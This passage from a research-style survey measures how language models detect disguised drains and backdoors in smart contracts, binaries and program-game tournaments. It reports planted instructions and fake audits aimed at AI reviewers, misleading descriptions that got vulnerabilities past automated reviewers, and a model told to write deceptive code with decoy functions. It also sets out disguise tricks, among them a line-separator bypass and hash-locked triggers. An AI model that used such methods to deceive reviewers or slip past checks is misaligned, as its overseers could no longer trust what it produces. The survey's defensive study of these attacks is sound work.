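The warning also failed on the two contracts with embedded instructions, where it should have been most useful. Many models noticed the instructions but still missed the drain. Of the 656 runs that missed it in these contracts, 292 quoted the planted text or identified it as manipulation. An honest developer has no reason to plant such text, so the text alone was strong evidence of bad intent. Grok 4 refused to answer in 15 runs on these contracts, and Schefold infers that it treated the text as an attack on itself rather than as evidence to report.

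The checklist, which asked about specific matters such as withdrawals and hidden functions, had the clearest effect. It almost eliminated rationalization of the fake-audit contract and produced 32 correct alarms about it, more than any other prompt. But because models had to name something specific, they also invented 45 drains, compared with between 2 and 9 under each of the other prompts.

### The same contracts as source code

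Schefold repeated part of the test with source code, using eight models, eight contracts and one prompt. Six of the contracts had a drain and accounted for 240 runs, while the two honest ones accounted for another 80. The models detected the drain in 100 of the 240 runs (41.7 percent) when given bytecode and in 235 (97.9 percent) when given source code. The bytecode result is close to the 41.0 percent for undisguised drains in the main test, but this is a coincidence.

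The models found the drain in the fake-audit contract in all 40 runs, although five answers understated how serious it was. They made one false accusation in 40 runs on the honest vault, a rate of 2.5 percent. With so few runs, the true rate of false accusations could be anywhere from almost zero to about 13 percent.

Language models understand bytecode poorly, partly because compilation removes the names and readable structure of the source code. *Revealing Adversarial Smart Contracts through Semantic Interpretation and Uncertainty Estimation*, a 2025 paper about detecting contracts that attack other contracts, gives another reason, which is that models learn mostly from source code. Translating the bytecode into a more readable intermediate form helps only partly, because 87 percent of the translations were too long for a typical model's input.

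Source code lets a reader check an author's claims. A model that reads "this function only updates the accounts" can look at the lines below and see a transfer. In bytecode, the claim may be one of the few things a model can easily read, and checking it means following hundreds of low-level instructions. Schefold uses this difference to explain why misleading comments hardly affected models' reviews of source code in Thornton's 9,366 trials. However, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites other work in which fabricated safety claims in comments did help code evade detection.

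When a contract's source code is unavailable, a language model can try to reconstruct it. Qin, Song and Gervais (2026) warn in *SCDBench* that the reconstructed code may compile and look plausible but behave differently from the original contract. A disguise could then survive the reconstruction, or the model could introduce a new fault.

The comparison shows that much of the difficulty in the main test came from the form in which the models received the program. In a program game, a player who may choose what to accept from the other side should therefore insist on source code and compile it independently. However, the 97.9 percent doesn't show that models can see through underhanded source code, because Schefold's contracts were designed to fool people reading bytecode, while Richards's exchange and Åkesson's warhead detector were designed to fool people reading the source. The comparison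 also left out two of the nine disguised contracts, including the hardest one, because they exist only as bytecode.

### How far the figures reach

The narrow confidence interval for the main result accounts for randomness in the models' answers on these 13 contracts, but not for the choice of contracts. When Schefold also accounted for differences between contracts, the gap was no longer statistically significant (p ≈ 0.11), because the comparison had only two undisguised drains. Two other examples could have been noticeably easier or harder.

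One of the nine disguised drains also turned out not to work. It calls tokens in a nonstandard way and can't move money out of an ordinary token, so a model that judged the contract harmless would have had some justification. Without this contract, the gap is 20.6 points.

Schefold, the sole author, developed the contracts with Claude Opus, which helped write the code and served as the test reader. Whenever Opus caught a drain, the next contract left out whatever had given it away. The detection rate for Opus therefore measures its performance against disguises tuned to defeat it. All the rates may also be lower than they would be for contracts by an author without such help. As a check, Schefold had Grok generate two more disguised contracts and gave them to 20 of the models. They detected the drains in 44 and 37 percent of runs, compared with an average of 21 percent for the original nine,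 though both rates were within the range for individual contracts in the original set. Opus found both drains in every run.

Other language models judged the 8,528 answers because there were too many to read by hand. The main judge, DeepSeek Reasoner, was told what each contract did and sorted the answers into categories. Its labels matched those of one human expert on 35 of 50 answers. That sample deliberately included many answers on which the judges had disagreed, so agreement on typical answers was probably higher. Still, the result depends on the judging method, since a simple majority vote among the judges would have given a gap of 28 points instead of 20.

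The count of rationalized answers depends even more on the judges. DeepSeek Reasoner found only 84 rationalized answers about the fake-audit contract. The other 121 came from a rule that let a second judge, Gemini Flash, reclassify apparent misses. If Gemini was wrong about all 121, rationalization was much rarer than reported and the models missed more drains, but the number of correct alarms would not change.

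Two measures that didn't involve judges were also lower for disguised drains, but the gaps were smaller than in the main result. The models named the exact code that identifies the drain function in 51.9 percent of runs on undisguised drains and 40.5 percent of runs on disguised ones. They gave a rating of 3 or more in 89.8 and 83.3 percent of runs, respectively.

The models date from early 2026 or earlier, and each examined the bytecode only once. A newer model, or one that can use tools and run the contract, might do much better.

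### Functions that look familiar

Models can also misread source code, even when it is short and contains no misleading claims. Bernstein, Beste and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know This Function*, exploited models' tendency to recognize a common function and assume that it does the usual thing. One of their examples, slightly shortened, tests whether a letter is a vowel:

```
def is_vowel(c):
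    return c in "aeioAEIOU"
```

The lowercase u is missing, so the function returns false for "u", but the models tended to answer that it returns true. Sohn's vote counter, which tested twice for a lowercase n, could mislead a human reader in much the same way.

An author can use such a function to guard a branch:

```
if is_vowel('u'):
    return COOPERATE
return DEFECT
```

A reader who mistakes the function for the standard one will predict cooperation, but this program always defects. A single test run would expose it. An author who also wanted the program to pass tests would have to combine the misleading function with a rare trigger.

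Bernstein and colleagues inserted ten such functions into 50 short Python programs and asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash what each program would output. To control for the added length, they also inserted the correct versions of the same functions. They then translated the functions into three other languages. The table shows the share of correct predictions, averaged over the models.

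| Language | Original program | With the correct function | With the altered function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 89.1% | 86.3% | 16.7% |
| C | 70.9% | 79.5% | 24.6% |
| Rust | 77.7% | 78.9% | 19.3% |
| Go | 85.1% | 79.0% | 21.8% |

With every name replaced by random characters, the models still predicted correctly only 18.9 percent of the time in the altered programs. The function names therefore weren't the main cause of the errors, and the models seem to have recognized the functions by their structure.

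Bernstein and colleagues generated altered functions automatically and kept only those that fooled GPT-4o, so these figures don't mean that models overlook five out of six small errors. In two series of 1,000 attempts, 81 and 88 worked. But an attacker needs only one success, which cost a few cents, and functions chosen to fool GPT-4o usually fooled the other two models as well. Wheeler had made a similar point about compilers, since an attacker can keep testing code in private until it produces no warnings.

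As in Schefold's test, warning the models did little to help. Bernstein and colleagues described the trick to them, gave an example and told them to check the logic instead of relying on familiar patterns. The average for altered programs was 16.7 percent both with and without the warning.

Three models that reason at length, OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did much better in an informal trial and recognized most of the altered functions. However, one change to a standard routine for calculating powers reduced their correct predictions from 100 to 13 percent on average, and Claude Opus 4.1 got none right. The three models in the main experiment were old by late 2026, so the low percentages in the table are poor estimates for current models. The informal trial suggests that the weakness had become rarer by 2025 but had not disappeared.

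*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) proposes that a model may find fewer faults in a change when told that it comes from a long-standing contributor, and more when told that the contributor is new. *Trusting the Tool* cites an experiment in which Alexopoulos and colleagues wrote misleading descriptions for proposed code changes. By revising the descriptions repeatedly, they got 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities past automated reviewers. Crude descriptions sometimes had the opposite effect because the reviewers treated them as suspicious.

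### Backdoors in compiled programs

Schefold's models had to read bytecode unaided, but models in the BinaryAudit benchmark could use a human specialist's tools. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) describe the benchmark in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*. They added backdoors, hidden ways for an outsider to take control, to four open-source network programs, including a web server, and gave the models only the compiled versions. The models could run Ghidra, a tool developed by the US National Security Agency that turns machine code into approximate C. For most tasks, a model had to give the location of the function with the backdoor, so correctly guessing that a backdoor existed wasn't enough.

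Grabowski and colleagues thought a skilled person could find the backdoors relatively easily. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 49 percent of the tasks, Gemini 3 Pro solved 44 percent, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 37 percent. On programs without a backdoor, the models reported a backdoor or another nonexistent problem 28 percent of the time.

In one success, Claude Opus 4.5 was helped by a function name left in the program, a web server with a backdoor that ran any command sent in an undocumented header of a web request. The model first searched the program's text for suspicious words and found nothing. It then listed the system functions that the program's libraries use, noticed one that runs commands, and traced it to a function named `li_check_debug_header`. It correctly identified a "debug header" that runs commands as a classic backdoor. The search took less than five minutes. A more careful attacker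 would have removed the name.

Claude Opus 4.6 missed an equally simple backdoor in dnsmasq, a program that assigns addresses to the devices on a network. Seven added lines let any of those devices send a message containing a command, which dnsmasq then runs. The model found the function and identified that it runs commands. But because dnsmasq also runs scripts for legitimate purposes, the model treated the function as probably legitimate and didn't check where the command came from.

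Here the model rationalized without any help from the attacker. The fake audit had given Schefold's models an excuse, but this model took one from its general knowledge of the program. Any large program does many unusual things for good reasons, so a well-informed reader can often think of an innocent explanation. The same failure occurs with source code. In *Needles and haystacks*, a test on known bugs by the security company Semgrep, a DeepSeek model correctly assessed a bug that the program's developers had introduced by mistake, then concluded that the code wasn't vulnerable.

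Size was a bigger problem than in Schefold's test. The programs had hundreds or thousands of functions, and the backdoor often took up about a dozen lines. A human specialist would begin with the parts that handle data from outside, but the models often examined functions at random or searched for obvious keywords. Some used up their capacity on legitimate libraries. The task was no easier when the models only had to say which of three programs contained a backdoor, without giving its location, though Grabowski and colleagues had expected it to be.

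Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the benchmark's results page, covers 26 models, the latest from about March 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro also found 49 percent of the backdoors, with false alarms on 17 percent of the clean programs. GPT-5.2-Codex found 46 percent with no false alarms at its longest reasoning setting, but only 9 percent at its normal setting. The newer GPT-5.4 found 18 percent at best. A later model is therefore not necessarily better at finding backdoors, and the amount of reasoning can matter more than the choice of model.

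The absence of false alarms is encouraging, because a model that raises few can be useful even if it misses half the backdoors. But the benchmark has only 33 tasks in three categories, so it can't include many clean programs, and a model that wrongly flags several percent of clean programs might well flag none of these. Grabowski and colleagues think practical use would require a false alarm rate below 0.001 percent, because nearly all software is safe.

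Neither Schefold's test nor the BinaryAudit results include models from the second half of 2026, so their figures probably understate what the best current models can do. Nobody can tell by how much without rerunning the tests.

### Why the contest entries make a poor test

No published study appears to have tested language models on entries to either the underhanded C contest or the underhanded Solidity contest, although the entries might seem to be ready-made material for such tests.

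Simply testing models on the winning programs would give results that are hard to interpret, because the programs have been on the internet for years, together with their authors' explanations, the judges' comments and articles about them. Models' training data probably includes many of these pages, a problem researchers call contamination. A model that points to the two meanings of `float_t` in Åkesson's program may have worked it out from the code or may be repeating Åkesson's explanation.

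Its effect on the results could be large. Suppose that a model can find 40 percent of the faults in programs it has never encountered, and that it remembers the solutions to half of the contest entries. It would then find

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7

or 70 percent of the faults. Someone who relied on that figure would expect a miss rate of 30 percent on new programs, when it would really be 60 percent.

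Changing the names and layout of an entry might not stop a model from relying on memory, since the models in Bernstein and colleagues' experiment recognized common functions even under random names. It would be better to give the model each entry twice, once as submitted and once with the fault repaired. Repairing Sohn's program means changing one lowercase n to a capital. A model that reads the code should report a fault only in the original, while one that relies on memory may report it in both. The repaired programs would also provide a false alarm rate, which the contests never had.

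The safest approach is to write new programs and keep them private. Vals AI's *ReverseEngBench* tests how well models analyze compiled programs. It uses 19 programs that its developers wrote from scratch, averaging almost 17,000 lines each. The developers report that experts spent more than 5,000 hours on the benchmark.

Even a new test stays uncontaminated only while its solutions are secret. Schefold put his contracts, prompts and the models' answers online on 29 April 2026 so that others could check his results. Quesma has also published all of BinaryAudit's tasks. Any model trained on data from after these releases may have learned the answers, so a higher score wouldn't by itself prove that it reads disguised code better.

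## What imperfect reading does to cooperation between programs

Programmers have also hidden things in actual program games, where the reader is often another program. Users of the website LessWrong ran two tournaments in which each entry could read its opponent's source code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner later had language models write the competing programs.

### Entries that ignored the code

In 2013, LessWrong user AlexMennen ran a prisoner's dilemma tournament with 21 entries. Each entry was a function written in Scheme that received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to choose a move. Each pair played once. According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the three highest-scoring programs ignored their opponents' source code and moved at random. The winner, by Margaret Sy, was set to defect 80 percent of the time.

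Many other programs ran their opponents' code to predict their moves. This fails against random play, because the simulated move and the real one are separate random draws. Even if Sy's entry cooperated in a simulation, it still had an 80 percent chance of defecting in the real game.

The ranking was partly luck. Three identical programs that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28 points. When another user repeated the tournament 100 times, Sy's program came third on average, and Quinn's had the best average. Quinn's program cooperated with the three programs that always cooperated and waited nine seconds before defecting against everyone else, so an opponent that ran it twice would exceed the time limit and score nothing. Quinn expected such opponents to discover that the program would defect, and wanted to deny them the single point they would get for defecting in return.

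The lowest-scoring entry judged opponents partly by searching their code for words such as "eval" and "thread". A user who examined it found that it would cooperate with an undisguised program that always defects, because that program contained none of those words.

### A betrayal in the Darwin Game

A user called lsusr announced a longer tournament in *The Darwin Game* (2020). Two programs play at least 100 turns, and on each turn both choose a whole number from 0 to 5. If the numbers add up to 5 or less, each program scores its own number. Otherwise neither scores. Two programs that take turns playing 2 and 3 therefore share the maximum of 5 points per turn. Each entrant starts with 100 copies, and a program's share of the points in one round determines its share of the copies in the next.

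Several players formed a group whose programs, called CloneBots, would cooperate with each other until a "showdown" in round 90. The programs shared most of their code, but each member could add a private section, the payload, to take over after the showdown. Before cooperating, a CloneBot checked that its opponent's source code matched its own up to the payload, and that every line after that point began with at least eight spaces, to keep the payload inside its section of the program.

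A player called Multicore joined the group to betray it and spent more than eight hours looking for a way past the check. The solution was an obscure character, the ASCII group separator. Python's function for splitting text into lines treats this character as the end of a line, but the Python interpreter doesn't. Multicore used it in place of ordinary line breaks, beginning at a comment in the shared code. The check split the text at these characters and found the shared code, line by line. The interpreter treated the result as one long comment, skipped it and ran Multicore's own code.

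Forster had won the 2020 Solidity contest with a similar mismatch between what an editor displays and what the compiler reads. In the Darwin Game, the reader was a program rather than a person, but the text it read also differed from the code that ran.

Multicore's program cooperated with the clones while using its own strategy against everyone else. According to lsusr's closing post for *The Darwin Game* (2020), the program took the lead between rounds 21 and 40 and eventually eliminated every other entry. The betrayal may not fully explain the win. Multicore had also persuaded two people to submit weak programs for it to exploit, and in an earlier run with a faulty game engine the same program had died out in round 243.

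Vanilla_cabs, who organized the group, planned to catch traitors by leaving an obvious hole in the check and asking whoever reported it to look for subtler ones. Only one member reported it, late in the week. Vanilla_cabs didn't trust this member, who had asked for changes that made the shared code easier to simulate. The member turned out to be honest, so a false alarm had left the group without a second inspector. Multicore had applied late, but Vanilla_cabs felt unable to refuse the application because the group was close to its minimum size of six.

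Another member had estimated a 5 percent chance that any CloneBot would get around the restrictions, and later called that forecast embarrassing. An outsider called Measure had been more suspicious and asked how surprised the group would be if someone bypassed the check.

An earlier post in *The Darwin Game* (2020) describes how Measure's own entry, MeasureBot, attacked AbstractSpyTreeBot, which simulated its opponent before each move. When simulated, MeasureBot searched the interpreter's list of running functions, found the program simulating it, and replaced that program's move function with one that always returned 0. MeasureBot could then win by 500 points to 0. AbstractSpyTreeBot lost control of its own moves, whereas the wallets Zengo tested only received wrong predictions from their simulations.

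### Programs written by language models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether language models could read strategies that nobody had disguised. They took 239 programs from a public library for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked twelve models to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time with comments and revealing class names removed, and 84 percent with all the other names also replaced by random ones. The models did worse on programs that use randomness.

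On honest code, the best model gave 29 wrong answers out of 239. The figures don't separate programs wrongly trusted from programs wrongly suspected, so they give neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate. The test also covers only one opponent and ten rounds, so a program that waits until round eleven to defect would correctly count as cooperative.

In a second experiment, the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs for two games and could revise them nine times after seeing its opponent's previous version. The researchers told it either to maximize its score, to maximize it cooperatively, or to maximize it using deception where that helped. The deceptive version could mislead the opponent through "your code's logic or presentation".

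GPT-4o classified the programs and regularly found feints, code designed mainly to mislead, only in those with the deceptive goal. But GPT-4o could see each author's private plan, which the opponent could not, so the count measures attempts to deceive, not successful deceptions. The deceptive programs did not score much better than their opponents.

In one case, a game about collecting coins on a grid, the model planned to predict its opponent's next move and choose the best reply. It intended to hide this with a decoy function called `naive_greedy_move` and a comment describing a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". It also planned to copy helper functions from the opponent's program so that its code would look "harmless and familiar". The finished program has neither the decoy nor the comment, and the prediction loop is not disguised. According to the model, the opponent's program wasn't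 examining the decision logic of the model's program anyway.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which kinds of program would spread if successful ones were copied more often. In the coin game, the plain score-maximizers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative programs was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

In a separate test, DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs that cooperate with similar programs. The programs judged similarity with simple text searches, and the instructions suggested clues such as the length of the code or how often the word "DEFECT" appears. After a round of mutual cooperation, the programs cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. But every opponent was another program of the same kind, so nobody tried to fool the text searches.

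*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) likewise treats language models as approximate interpreters that could make program equilibrium practical. How well this works against a dishonest programmer depends on how often the model misinterprets the program and how much harm each error does.

### When hiding pays

Suppose a reader examines each program before playing a single game with it. The reader flags a disguised program with probability d (the detection rate) and an honest one with probability f (the false alarm rate). If the reader flags the program, both sides defect. Otherwise the reader cooperates, as does an honest program, but a disguised program defects.

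Let T be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation, P the payoff for mutual defection and S the payoff for cooperating with a defector. The expected payoffs for the two programs are

honest: (1 − f)R + fP

disguised: (1 − d)T + dP

Honesty pays better if

d > [(T − R) + f(R − P)] / (T − P)

With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this simplifies to d > 0.5 + f/2. A reader that never raises a false alarm must therefore catch more than half of the disguised programs. False alarms raise the threshold because they reduce the reward for honesty.

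The table applies this to Schefold's figures for language models that read smart contracts.

| What the models read | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Threshold | Honest program earns | Disguised program earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bytecode, average disguise | 21.0% | 6.8% | 53.4% | 2.86 | 4.16 |
| Bytecode, hardest disguise | 2.3% | 6.8% | 53.4% | 2.86 | 4.91 |
| Source code | 97.9% | 2.5% | 51.3% | 2.95 | 1.08 |

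An author has reason to hide a defection if they expect a typical model to read only the bytecode, but not if they expect it to read the source code. The strongest models do better on bytecode than typical ones. With extended reasoning, Claude Opus detected about 76 percent of the disguised drains, which would deter hiding unless it also flagged more than half of all honest programs. But an author can choose the disguise, so the detection rate for the best available disguise matters more than the average.

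These results apply to program games only if several assumptions hold. The contracts were disguised for readers of bytecode, so the source code rate may greatly overstate the rate for programs disguised in source code. A reader that excuses a theft would cooperate and lose, so the relevant rate on bytecode is about 17 percent. Each false alarm rate is based on a single honest contract.

The calculation also assumes that the trigger fires in every game. Suppose instead that it fires in a fraction q of games and the program cooperates in the rest. An unflagged disguised program then earns an average of R + q(T − R). With the usual payoffs and no false alarms, honesty pays better if

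d > q / (1 + q)

For a trigger that fires in one game out of ten, the threshold is only 9 percent, because the author risks losing ordinary cooperation in every game to gain 2 extra points in a tenth of them. A rare trigger is harder to find by testing, but it also limits what the program can earn, unless the author can save it for games with unusually high stakes.

High stakes raise the threshold sharply. If a successful betrayal is worth 100 points instead of 5 and is triggered every time, a reader must catch 98.0 percent of disguised programs, even if it raises no false alarms. The 97.9 percent catch rate for source code would fall just short.

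Adding readers catches more disguised programs but also causes more false alarms. Suppose several bytecode readers work independently, each has the average rates in the table, and a single flag rejects a program. It would take five readers to make honesty the better strategy. Together they would catch 69 percent of disguised programs and reject 30 percent of honest ones. Real readers would probably do worse, because they tend to share blind spots, as the three models in TrapHunter did.

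### What a clean verdict is worth

A player who has received a report that a program looks safe wants to know how likely it is to be disguised anyway. If a fraction h of all programs are disguised, the probability for an unflagged one is

h(1 − d) / [h(1 − d) + (1 − h)(1 − f)]

Suppose that 10 percent of programs are disguised. With the average rates for bytecode, the probability after a clean verdict is

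0.079 / (0.079 + 0.8388) ≈ 8.6 percent

so the reading has hardly reduced the original 10 percent. Counting excused thefts as misses makes it 9.0 percent. With a detection rate of 97.9 percent and the same 6.8 percent false alarm rate, the probability falls to about 0.25 percent, or one program in 400.

Whether this difference matters depends on how much the player loses by being cheated. With the usual payoffs, cooperating with an unflagged program earns 3(1 − u) on average, where u is the probability that the program is disguised, and refusing earns 1. Cooperation is therefore better as long as u is below two thirds. A player facing a 10 percent risk would cooperate without reading anything, and neither verdict would change that decision.

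Now suppose the player loses 100 points if cheated, so that S = −100. The player should cooperate only if u is below 2/103, or about 1.9 percent. A clean verdict based on source code lowers the risk enough to make cooperation worthwhile, but one based on bytecode leaves it more than four times too high.

If disguised programs earn 4.16 points and honest ones 2.86, more authors will start to hide defections, and the share of disguised programs will rise above 10 percent. With the usual payoffs and the average bytecode reader, players would still do best to cooperate with unflagged programs until about 70 percent of all programs were disguised, by which point most of the benefit of cooperation would be gone.

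### What no reader can do

Better readers would raise the detection rate, but no reader can be perfect. By Rice's theorem, a result from the theory of computation, no procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has a behavioral property that some programs have and others lack, such as cooperating with the program reading it.

A short program illustrates the problem. Suppose that someone has built a supposedly perfect reader, and let `my_source` stand for the program's own text:

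```
def play(opponent_source):
    if reader(my_source) == "cooperates":
        return DEFECT
    return COOPERATE
```

The program defects if the reader predicts cooperation and cooperates if the reader predicts defection, so the reader can avoid a mistake only by never answering.

One participant in the 2013 tournament argued that analyzing an opponent's source code isn't guaranteed to reveal anything interesting unless its author wrote it to be easy to analyze. Another replied that a reader could still recognize every program that always cooperates and every program that always defects, as long as it could treat all other programs either way. Rice's theorem rules out a reader that is right about every program, but it allows one that sometimes outputs "I don't know" and then defects.

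A time limit removes the theoretical obstacle. If every program must finish within ten seconds, a reader could in principle run it on all possible inputs. In practice, an author can easily make the number of inputs too large by locking the trigger behind a hash:

```
if sha256(note) == LOCK:
    return DEFECT
```

Here `note` is a piece of text among the program's inputs, and `LOCK` is a fixed 256-bit number. The author picks a secret note and uses its hash as `LOCK`. Anyone can read these two lines, but guessing a note that hashes to `LOCK` would take around 10^77 attempts. Symbolic execution doesn't help, because it would have to reverse the hash function. A reader can't tell whether the author knows a suitable note or typed in random digits.

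The hash hides the trigger but not the branch. A reader who sees that the program defects under a condition nobody can check may refuse to cooperate. To avoid this, the author has to hide the branch too.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study that problem as a formal game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. An attacker changes a function's answer on one randomly chosen input, the trigger, while leaving almost all its other answers the same. The defender receives the changed function and one input and must decide whether that input is the trigger. They show that if a powerful form of cryptographic obfuscation is possible, no efficient defender can succeed for circuits in general, which can represent any program with a fixed running time.

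They find that efficient defense is possible for small decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions. Each question visibly narrows the range of inputs, so a branch that few inputs reach is easy to recognize. This result depends on the trigger being chosen at random, whereas the author of a program in a program game can choose it freely. But it suggests that a reader's chances depend heavily on what kinds of program the players may submit.

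### Refusing what one cannot follow

In a program game, a program can defect against any opponent whose code it fails to understand, so it doesn't have to understand every program. Authors who want cooperation would then have to write code that is easy to check. FairBot already defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it.

After the 2013 tournament, participants proposed several such rules. Some wanted a version of Scheme or Python without timers, threads or most libraries. Another suggested that each program come with proofs about its behavior, which the tournament software would check. But a restriction that makes programs easier to read can also make them worse at reading others. When one participant proposed a language that allows only loops with a limit fixed in advance, so that every program must finish, another objected that programs in such a language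 couldn't simulate arbitrary opponents.

One participant planned to submit a program that treated unfamiliar language features as defection, but didn't finish it. He later looked through the 21 entries and found that the four longest used multithreading, and that another used a nonstandard loop and changed the values of its variables. Banning these features would have excluded those five entries. Another participant warned him that such a policy would lead to too many mutual defections to win.

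In the Darwin Game, Multicore wanted to simulate opponents but feared hidden attacks, so the program ran only those with at most two opening parentheses in their source code. Every entry needed two to define its required functions, which left none for calling anything dangerous. The rule protected Multicore from MeasureBot but also excluded nearly everything else. Multicore ended up simulating only two programs, both submitted by friends to help. One simple program failed the test because of an unnecessary pair of parentheses.

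The cost of such a rule can be compared with its benefit. Suppose that it keeps out all disguised programs but also refuses a fraction r of honest ones, and that the player would otherwise cooperate with everyone. Each honest program refused costs the player R − P, or 2 points, and each disguised one kept out saves P − S, or 1 point. If a fraction h of programs are disguised, the rule is worthwhile when

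r < h / [2(1 − h)]

If 10 percent of programs are disguised, the rule is worth adopting only if it refuses fewer than about one honest program in 18. The ban on unusual features in the 2013 tournament would have refused almost a quarter of all entries, though not all of these were honest, since one defected in every match. But if a player loses 100 points when cheated, it should adopt the rule however many honest programs the rule refuses.

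Authors who know the rule in advance can reduce its drawbacks by adapting their programs, but some will drop out instead. After Multicore's betrayal, a member of the group said they should have required every payload to fit on a single line, which would have blocked the trick, but worried that this would have annoyed others into leaving. Vanilla_cabs feared that some would have submitted programs that didn't work.

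A restricted language doesn't expose every disguise, either. Sohn's vote counter tested twice for a small n, an error possible in almost any language. The CloneBot check was also a restriction on form, and Multicore got past it because the checker and the interpreter divided the text into lines differently. A safer checker would parse the program the same way the interpreter does.

### How program games differ from the precedents

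Underhanded contests, honeypots and program games put readers in different positions, so a detection rate from one may not apply to another.

| | Underhanded contests | Honeypots | Program games so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's stake | None | The payment sent to the contract | Points, with a prize of half a bitcoin in 2013 |
| Length of programs | 54 and 66 lines for two C winners | A few functions in the published examples | 76 lines on average in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's test set, over 250 in Multicore's entry |
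| Adaptation | Authors revise in private, and judges know there is a fault | Most repeat authors reuse one technique, and readers warn each other | Players can revise after reading the other side's last program |
| Repeated play | None | Usually one victim per contract | One round in 2013, at least 100 turns per match in the Darwin Game |

The programs in all three settings are mostly short, which makes them easier to check. An agreement between companies or governments could involve programs as long as commercial voting software, and even a careful reader would probably find fewer of the faults in them. The stakes would also be much higher than in the tournaments, which would raise the threshold for deterrence.

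The author of a disguised program can adapt to its reader more easily in a program game than in a contest. Craver's entrants couldn't ask the judges in advance whether a disguise would work. In a program game, the reader is part of a program that the other side may be able to see. An author who has a copy can test drafts against it, as Multicore did with the group's official checking tool. A player whose code must be open can't easily follow Wheeler's advice to keep some checks secret.

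Repeated play can favor honest programs because a betrayal is visible afterwards, even if nobody noticed it in the code. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, programs analyzed their opponents' source code most in the first version and much less later, when they could respond to earlier behavior instead.

The prospect of future games also gives the reader a stronger punishment. Suppose that a flagged program loses L points in addition to receiving the payoff for mutual defection. Honesty then pays better if

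d > [(T − R) + f(R − P + L)] / (T − P + L)

As the punishment L grows, the rate at which the reader must flag disguised programs approaches f, the rate at which it flags honest ones. A harsh enough punishment can therefore make even a poor reader effective, as long as it flags disguised programs more often than honest ones. With the average bytecode rates, L must exceed about 9.1 points. Exclusion from five later games would be enough, because each lost chance to cooperate loses the program 2 points. The same punishment would fall on the 6.8 percent of honest programs that the reader wrongly flags.

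Exclusion works only if the author can't return under another name, and on Ethereum anyone can open a new account. It also doesn't deter an author who waits to defect until the last game, or until one valuable enough to outweigh all later cooperation. The CloneBot entrants had openly planned for late defection by agreeing that their programs would cooperate only until round 90.
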